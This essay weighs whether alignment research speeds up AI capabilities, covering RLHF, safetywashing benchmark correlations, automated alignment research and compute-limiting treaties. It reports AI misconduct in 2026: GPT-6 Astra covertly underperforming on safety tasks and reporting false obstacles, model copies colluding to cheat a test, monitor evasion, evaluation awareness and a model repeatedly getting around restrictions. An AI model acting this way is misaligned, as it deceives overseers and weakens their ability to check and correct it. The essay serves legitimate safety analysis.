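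*What just happened?* (2026), by a former alignment researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, covers the rest of this history much more critically. OpenAI found that its raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the training aimed to please raters like these. Several researchers with alignment motives also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model able to look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT took techniques from InstructGPT and much of its code from WebGPT, and it brought many billions of dollars into the field.

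Something similar happened at the other leading companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from alignment work at OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start work on its first large language model and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected RLHF to fail but later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

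### Was it worth it?

Christiano defends RLHF research on several grounds. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small too. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and if RLHF was commercially important, other people would have developed it soon enough. Avoiding it would also have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and they would have caught up more abruptly later. The research was also useful for safety because researchers can't productively study the failures of a basic solution until somebody has built one. Christiano does not claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety, and guesses that their own contribution brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

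Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF and compared the product's effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. He was then probably happy to agree. But Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, whereas Habryka thought the release had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards general AI and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

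Habryka later found further evidence in Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney. Microsoft had apparently trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and it was erratic enough that Habryka called it "economically unviable". This is only weak evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well, because the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess and Sydney also searched the web, which gave users extra ways to provoke it.

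Christiano's replaceability argument seems weaker to me than the argument about size, because the people most likely to develop RLHF instead were often alignment researchers too. *What just happened?* calls this a colossal coordination failure. Even if each researcher is right that a colleague with the same worries would do the work anyway, the group as a whole can still speed up capabilities, so the argument may excuse one person's decision but can't excuse the community's.

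The argument about an abrupt catch-up has a similar problem. People have used it to defend speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit the overall pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a later surge from unused computing power, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. An abrupt transition could still be worse than a gradual one, but people who make this argument should name a specific bottleneck that will hold and show some willingness to leave it alone.

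Even Habryka's estimate amounts to a few months, so whether the work was worthwhile depends on what safety gained in return. Christiano could point to a working method that later research builds on. *What just happened?* replies that the next step, a principled way for people to verify what AI systems do, more or less never came, and that Anthropic increasingly handed the checking to AI systems. The essay's history is more convincing than its judgements about people's motives, which are hard to establish from outside. It does show that describing a project as alignment work is poor evidence about the project's effects.

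### Measuring the overlap

Arguments about a single technique depend on guesses about what would have happened without it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead measured whether the tests that researchers use to track safety are really tests of general capability. If they are, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress.

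The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a range of ordinary capability tests, and rescale each test so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and 26 chat models.
2. Find the single weighted combination of the tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's total on this combination is its capability score. For the chat models, it captured about 71% of all the variation in the test scores.
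3. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety test, with the safest model ranked highest, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose there are only five models, and two invented safety tests rank them as follows, where 5 is the most capable or the safest:

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
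| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. For truthfulness, only C and D have ranks that differ from their capability ranks, each by one place, so D is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, D is 26 and the correlation is −30%. Building a more capable model could therefore improve the truthfulness score, but it would not work for jailbreaks.

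The real results varied just as widely. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
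| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

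About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. Scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability while scores on tests of moral behaviour fell, which is roughly what one would expect if a capable model can know what is right without being inclined to do it. Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such intuitions without measuring, and the results for BBQ, a test of social bias, support them. Scores on the version with ambiguous questions had a −37.3% correlation with capability, compared with 76.8% for the version in which the text gives the answer. The second version was meant only as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety measure.

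A safety measure can correlate with capabilities because its formula depends on accuracy. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and for another both figures are 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model scores much better because it is more accurate, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that drops the accuracy term.

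### What the correlations cannot show

These figures describe tests and don't show whether safety research advances capabilities. If every developer adopted a training technique that made any model more honest and changed nothing else, the more capable models might still get the best honesty scores. The correlation would then stay high, even though the technique had no effect on capabilities. To measure such an effect directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the technique and compare both their safety and their capability. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can isolate a safety property, but they think researchers tend to abandon such conventions once a test becomes popular.

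The results for scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, illustrate the problem. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with general capabilities for two sets of questions used in this research, QuALITY and GPQA. This is unsurprising, since a model's own score on hard questions measures its knowledge. Oversight researchers want to know whether a weaker judge can get correct answers out of a stronger model, and the correlation doesn't show whether their methods achieve this.

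A low correlation with general capability shows only that a test measures something else, which might be important or might be noise. It also leaves out commercial effects. Resistance to jailbreaks does not rise with capability, but it can help a company sell its model to more cautious customers.

The sample included models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Correlations can change as developers adopt new training methods, so Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them when methods change. For example, the negative correlation they found for sycophancy could disappear if developers learned to train sycophancy out of their best models more thoroughly than out of weaker ones.

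They also propose defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement. This would usefully keep relabelled capability work out of the field. But it would make safety research separable from capability research by definition, and it might exclude the project that raised S by 3 and F by 1. I would use the correlation as a reason to ask for more evidence about a project's benefits, not as a test of whether it counts as safety research.

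### Is alignment research just capability research?

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks there is nothing to separate, because "an aligned AI is simply a capable one" and alignment research is capability research that patches particular bugs. Decker was responding to *AI 2040*, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI systems to research alignment, and only then continue. Decker doubts that a period of "researching alignment" means anything, and compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers discover metal fatigue in an engine, regulators require inspections, and everyone moves on to the next problem. Decker expects AI to go the same way, because developers already train it to do what they want.

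The aviation analogy does not support that last step, because inspecting an engine for metal fatigue makes a plane less likely to crash without making it faster. *How hard a problem is alignment?* makes a similar point about steam engines, which worked quite well for a long time but frequently exploded and killed people. Work on their safety had its own style and pace. The correlations also fit poorly with Decker's view. If an aligned model were simply a capable one, the more capable models should have been less sycophantic, but they were more sycophantic.

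Scott Alexander, another blogger, argued against patching with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell and is enslaved by demons who are stronger but very slow, and mostly less intelligent. They beat Decker for mistakes and for trying to escape, and after a while Decker does neither. Delighted with the results, the demons decide to make millions of copies of Decker with superhuman strength. When Decker asks how they will stay in charge, they say they will deal with new problems as they come up, since that has worked so far. But the beatings only taught Decker to behave while the demons were in control. More beatings would not reveal what the copies will do once they are stronger than the demons.

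Patching works much less well on an AI system that has its own reasons to pass inspection than on an aeroplane, which doesn't try to conceal metal fatigue. A reader who replied to Decker made the technical point that when developers train a system to answer honestly, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what they expect to see. Finding out which is an alignment problem, and a system could be extremely capable even if nobody had solved it.

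The remaining dispute is whether AI systems resemble aeroplanes or captives. Alexander expected to be accused of treating AI too much like a person, and pointed to an incident in 2026 in which some 1,200 copies of an OpenAI research model, each supposedly working alone, set up a shared message board and worked out how to cheat on their test. This behaviour is not easily explained as a set of random, unrelated faults, but it does not prove lasting hidden goals either, since the copies were trying to score well on the test they had been given. Alexander's argument about spillover requires only that a capable system could resemble the captive, not that current systems do. If one could, making a system capable does not by itself make it trustworthy.

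Decker's argument is stronger when applied to techniques. The same training methods can serve both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did. Decker also argues that researchers will find nothing deep without working with the actual systems. That would make alignment research hard to separate from capabilities research, even if its aim is different.

### Alignment problems that slow capability down

A system that ignores instructions or makes up results is less useful, so some alignment problems themselves limit capabilities. Sydney is an example, if Habryka is right about it. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle for the developer, while leaving it unsolved has an effect somewhat like restraining capabilities.

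Leaving alignment problems unsolved would be a strange way to restrain AI development. Christiano compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. Developers also have strong reasons to fix these problems themselves, and they don't always need alignment research to do so. Irving recalled that when OpenAI's researchers struggled to get language models to follow instructions, they decided to make the models stronger.

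More importantly, alignment failures slow capabilities only if customers or developers notice them. A model that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving is still a useful product before then. The obvious alignment problems therefore slow capabilities most, while those most relevant to a loss of control may hardly slow them. This gives safety researchers a reason to leave the obvious problems to companies, which will pay to solve them, and to work on failures that would not affect sales. Such work should also do less to advance capabilities directly, though developers might still move faster because they believe their systems are safer.

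### Which work spills over least and most

In a 2023 comment on Tekofsky's *A Simple Alignment Typology*, Dan Hendrycks, who later worked on the safetywashing study, listed four areas with little spillover:

- Detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in particular situations. Finding them does not make a model more accurate.
- Detecting anomalies, such as rare events or unexpected behaviour.
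- Training models to avoid gaining more power than a task requires.
- Honesty, in the narrow sense of a model asserting only what it holds to be true. Truthfulness is broader and includes being right, so improving it usually means improving accuracy.

Removing dangerous knowledge also belongs on the list, since it takes an ability away. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who wrote the post, asked whether anyone thought the whole alignment problem could be solved without advancing capabilities. Hendrycks's list doesn't answer that question, because detecting a trojan, for example, is useful but still leaves someone to produce a model without one.

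How much a discovery spills over also depends on what researchers do with it. A commenter on *What just happened?* recalls that in early 2023, members of the research group ACS discussed how language models were limited by having no equivalent of the pen and paper people use to think. They saw fixing this as an easy way to improve capabilities, so they wrote nothing about it and returned to theory. The commenter adds that nobody gets credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Prevented spillovers also leave almost no trace, while people remember RLHF because it spread, so the known cases probably make spillover look less avoidable than it is.

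Methods at the other end make a model better at what users ask for. RLHF is the clear example. *What just happened?* predicts that scalable oversight will be another, because developers need reliable grades for tasks whose results are hard to check, and any method that supplies those grades also supplies training data. The essay warns that such methods may be good enough to improve current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. Developers would then get most of the capability gain but miss much of the safety gain.

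Automated alignment research probably has the most potential to advance capabilities as well. An AI system that can propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results for alignment can do much the same for capabilities. Supporters hope that systems will become good at alignment research without becoming equally good at capability research, or that developers will use them mainly for safety. The first hope looks doubtful because safety is hard to measure. AI systems will improve fastest at work with clear scores, and capability research has more of it. The second hope depends on whether developers limit the computing power they give to capability research.

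## Whether safety research needs more capable models

Safety research can speed up capability gains, and it may also depend on them. If researchers need more capable models to learn how to align them, holding back development also holds back the work that could make it safe. This is mainly a problem for capability restraint, since a developer that filters virology out of a model can still study whether the model is honest.

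### The dependence argument

The argument against halting development has three premises:

1. People learn how to align AI systems mainly by experimenting on them.
2. The failures that could lead to a catastrophe appear only in systems more capable than today's.
3. Experiments on weaker systems do not reliably show how to prevent those failures.

If all three are true, a halt would soon stop the most important alignment research and leave people little better prepared than before.

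The AI researcher Richard Ngo has defended the first premise. Someone suggested to him a worldwide ban on AI experiments until scholars had worked out how to keep a superintelligence aligned. Ngo doubted that the world could solve alignment that way, and compared it to asking medieval theologians to find the correct theory of physics without experiments. A critic replied that solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching dangerous capabilities too early might. Ngo did not dispute this, but he did dispute the claim that anyone knows alignment is the harder problem.

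The comparison with theologians counts against banning all experiments. A ban on training more capable models is much milder, because researchers could keep experimenting on existing ones. The case against that narrower ban therefore also needs the second and third premises.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a fuller argument that safety research needs more capable models, then argues against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field.) The argument is that researchers need highly capable systems to study, because it is often hard to tell whether results from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Highly capable systems could also do some of the research themselves. If safety research depends heavily on capable systems in either way, slowing AI development helps alignment researchers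 less than one might expect.

Some failures have become common only in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity work to see whether they would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs. Researchers who had only GPT-5.5 could easily have missed the problem. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation.

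But newer models differ from older ones in training methods as well as capability. If a failure comes from a new training method, researchers can reproduce it by applying that method to an older model.

Researchers can also create failures on purpose. A "model organism" is an AI model that researchers have given a known fault so that they can test ways of detecting or removing it. Older models can be useful for this work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever grades it. They took versions of OpenAI's older model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions leaned more towards what the grader wanted. This finding is directly relevant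 to loss of control, and it did not require a more capable model. The third premise therefore looks too strong as a general claim, though it may well be true of failures that depend on a system being cleverer than its supervisors.

### What successive models have taught

Much of the recent optimism about alignment comes from experience with successive models. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes several researchers who have become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly thinks safeguards can improve incrementally along with the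 models.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support. In July, more than 1,000 AI agents took part in a hacking incident that targeted Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The British results seem to conflict with this, but the institute tested for one kind of violation without the usual safeguards, so both findings could be right. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough or report its own work accurately enough. Testing caught the problem before release, but what OpenAI had learned earlier had not prevented it.

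Even Leike thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects many methods to start breaking down once they are. Researchers can only learn from failures they notice, and noticing them is becoming harder. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the next release was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of losing ground because the tests are probably becoming more misleading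 and the challenge is growing.

Developers can also learn the wrong lesson from an incident. In July, OpenAI took an internal model offline after it repeatedly got around restrictions to complete its tasks. Mowshowitz praised the decision in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* but warned that iteration works only if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom.

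Garriga-Alonso's argument also assumes that no single failure will be fatal. That is reasonable while models improve smoothly and people can still shut them down. It is less reasonable if AI systems speed up AI research, because developers would then have less time to work out what went wrong with one model before the next.

### Time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the dependence argument that much safety research depends on capability restraint. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if nobody can stop the model's release. Most researchers developing methods for safely using possibly misaligned models admit that these methods work only up to some level of capability. Unless someone keeps development below that level, the methods will eventually stop protecting people.

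They also argue, more generally, that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced after half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it and use it in their work. Researchers can then expect to make less safety progress at every level of capability, and less in total by the time AI reaches a dangerous level. Racing also gives developers a reason to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities.

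The argument that safety researchers need more time with each model is persuasive, even if the dependence argument is partly right and they also need more capable models. It is a reason not to race, but it does not show that stopping capability development is better than slowing it. If capabilities stayed fixed for long enough, researchers might run out of useful experiments.

The evidence about labour is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the documented time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New hires and researchers who changed focus both contributed, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. So a developer under heavy competition may still add safety researchers, at least after a serious failure. But the figure covers only human effort,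 and competition could have more influence on how a company divides its AI labour and computing power.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Developers already use AI to label a model's internal units, watch its reasoning for signs of cheating and pick out transcripts in which it only pretends to be aligned. In automated alignment research, AI systems would take over most of the research process.

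Carlsmith argues for using AI in alignment research by comparing the capability and safety feedback loops. If AI speeds up capability research while human labour still limits alignment research, the capability frontier will probably leave the safety range quickly unless people restrain it. Using AI for alignment too could let the safety range keep up, because each extension gives people safe access to more capable helpers. Carlsmith is optimistic enough about this, and worried enough about how hard a long global pause would be, to put a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that relies only on restraint or on human researchers.

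Carlsmith describes a view that AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and think that human researchers will need enhanced abilities to make that progress. Developing the technology for that would take a long time, so they favour a long pause.

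The main difficulty is circular. Before relying on an AI system's alignment research, people need some assurance that the system is not undermining it, but they want the research partly because they lack ways of getting that assurance. Carlsmith lists three serious concerns:

- Evaluation failure, in which people cannot tell good alignment research from bad.
- Differential sabotage, in which a system deliberately does worse work on safety than on other subjects.
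- Dangerous rogue options, which arise when a system capable enough to help is also capable enough to take power.

Sabotage is especially worrying because a misaligned system could use it to make sure that its successor is misaligned too.

Checking an AI researcher's work reduces this circularity, because the researcher then does not need to be perfectly aligned. Weaker models that people trust more can help with the checking. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof no matter who or what produced it. Some alignment research can be checked in a somewhat similar way. If an AI system designs a tool for finding hidden faults, people can try the tool on models in which they have planted faults themselves, but they have no such test for a claim that a superhuman successor will behave well.

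Some critics think that any system able to solve alignment could also outwit humanity, and that making it somewhat friendlier would not help. If they are right, no level of capability is both sufficient to solve alignment and safe. That conclusion seems premature if people can divide alignment research into small tasks and check each one, but nobody has shown that this is possible for all of it.

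### How AI performed at research in 2026

OpenAI's November report estimates how often AI agents can complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results depended heavily on the kind of work. Some of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report.

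| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

All of these tasks can contribute to capabilities, and several also matter for safety. The low score for building environments is discouraging because safety researchers need good evaluations to learn how a model behaves. The rates are hard to compare over time, since researchers may give the agents different tasks as the agents improve.

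People still come up with most research ideas. OpenAI's researchers on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on pretraining, the initial stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with suggesting important ideas. This hints that AI is contributing ideas to capabilities research sooner than to safety research, though the evidence is a few employees' recollections. Anthropic similarly reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing what to aim for.

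AI seems to have sped up capability research considerably at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of test scores. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

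METR's conclusions are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

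The estimate concerns capabilities, so it doesn't show how much AI has sped up safety research. Asking researchers would be a risky way to find out. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. If safety research has sped up by less than capability research, it is falling behind even though both are moving faster.

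### The case of GPT-6 Astra

There is one direct comparison between an AI system's work on safety and its work on capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they gave Astra safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, about sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

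OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the results. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions, while Sol had shown essentially no gap. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded explicit refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to hide that it was withholding help. The gap nearly disappeared, at 0.75 points, once OpenAI also excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

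OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Safety research often involves things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade its monitors. In Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which collects several researchers' reactions, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, suspects that safety tasks resemble requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to produce an outright refusal. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this account. The last exclusion is weaker evidence, because it may have removed the most sensitive tasks and left easier ones.

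If Hobbhahn is right, training against misuse has interfered with alignment research. In practice, limiting a model would then conflict with using it to make later models safer, though developers may be able to fix this. OpenAI traced the gap to reinforcement learning, during which it grew from almost nothing to 6 points, and found one automated grader that favoured secretly giving less help over either refusing openly or cooperating fully. Researchers could also remove the gap by subtracting the changes that one training dataset had made to the model's parameters, though they had not established the cause.

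An innocent motive would not make the behaviour harmless. Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. In everyday use at OpenAI, explicit decisions to silently withhold help appeared in the model's reasoning in only 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests, but these figures would miss any decision that left no trace there. Transformer quotes OpenAI's documentation as acknowledging that the company would probably be unable to catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. People found this failure partly because it was clumsy enough to hold up their projects. A system that returned plausible but subtly wrong results would be much harder to catch.

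### What researchers could do during a pause

A pause at the capability level of late 2026 would leave researchers plenty of work. They could find out why Astra underperforms, check whether the same training causes the problem in other models, and develop better tests for hidden faults. They could also train new models of similar capability in different ways and compare them. None of this requires a more capable system, but the pause would have to allow experiments and some new training.

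OpenAI has already used brief pauses like this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), it kept the internal model offline while it built new safeguards, and after the Hugging Face incident it suspended some reinforcement learning while it improved its security, testing and monitoring. In both cases people had a specific failure to investigate.

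Researchers cannot confirm that their solutions will work on systems that do not yet exist. The closest they can get is to develop a method on weaker models and then try it on the strongest one available. Repeated success would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence about systems that differ in kind, such as those that can reliably recognise a test.

How much researchers could accomplish also depends on how capable AI systems are when development stops. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but, given the precautions around them, cannot disempower humanity. If people can manage only limited restraint, Carlsmith would rather they used it there, because AI systems could then do much of the research. Pausing earlier would be safer in the meantime but leave more of the work to people, while pausing later would mean working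 with systems that could already take over. The pause proposed in *AI 2040* depends on the existence of this sweet spot.

Today's systems may be close to the lower end of this range. They do much of the experimental work but contribute few of the ideas, and GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour shows that ability is not enough if people cannot get the system to use it on safety. The upper end may also be close. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. After METR's report, Paul Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Mowshowitz reported. If the range is narrow and capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, people will have half as long to notice that they are in it and stop.

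That makes it dangerous to wait for the ideal moment. People could prepare by developing ways to check AI-produced alignment research before they have to rely on it. Carlsmith also points out that early restraint may make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the infrastructure they need. A plan to race towards the danger and stop at the last moment has to work despite the momentum the race has created.

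## How firmly AI development can be restricted, and for how long

A plan to stop at the right moment works only if someone can stop every relevant developer and keep them stopped long enough to be useful. The main obstacle today is political, but even if governments agreed, they would face a technical problem because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

### Who would have to hold back

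The simplest form of restraint is for a developer that is ahead of its rivals to slow down and spend the time on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. This needs nobody else's agreement, but leads are short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability scale and finds the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so roughly four months of progress separated the first model from the tenth. The gap between the best US and Chinese models has almost closed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about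 six months.

A developer can also leave the race. This frees its money and researchers for safety work that others can use, but the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before.

A government can restrict AI development by every company in its territory. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because states already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, and a serious effort to enforce a ban usually deters most people. But a national law does not bind companies abroad, and no international body has comparable power.

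That leaves agreement between countries, which would have to include at least the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was not cheating. Carlsmith mentions the treaty against biological weapons, which lacked effective verification. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

Some countries may refuse to join a treaty. The others could deny them chips, impose sanctions or, in the extreme, attack their data centres. Some strategists hope that the threat of mutual sabotage would restrain AI projects even without a treaty. Carlsmith thinks this would be dangerously unstable. He argues that it fails as soon as one country learns to defend itself, and that an attack on a great power's data centres could start a war. In practice, voluntary agreement and coercion overlap, since a country may agree to sign because its alternatives are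 worse.

### Why most proposals act on chips

Developers improve AI with more computing power, better algorithms and better data. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects, and training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. They also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Their size and power use make large data centres easy to notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), but that sites with fewer than 100 would be quite hard to find.

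Compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability, which nobody can measure before the model is trained. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a cap would stop that growth directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that researchers with more compute can test more ideas, so a cap might also slow research.

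Restricting a model is much easier before training than afterwards. A trained model can run on a few chips, and its parameters may take up only about a terabyte. *The Closing Window* describes as unsolved the problem of verifying that a developer has deleted every copy.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed using a compute threshold to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single international project, but already acknowledged that the threshold could become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper to build.

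### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a complete treaty. They want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
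| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Illegal |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ already existed by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train bigger ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and algorithms will improve.

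Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters. Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

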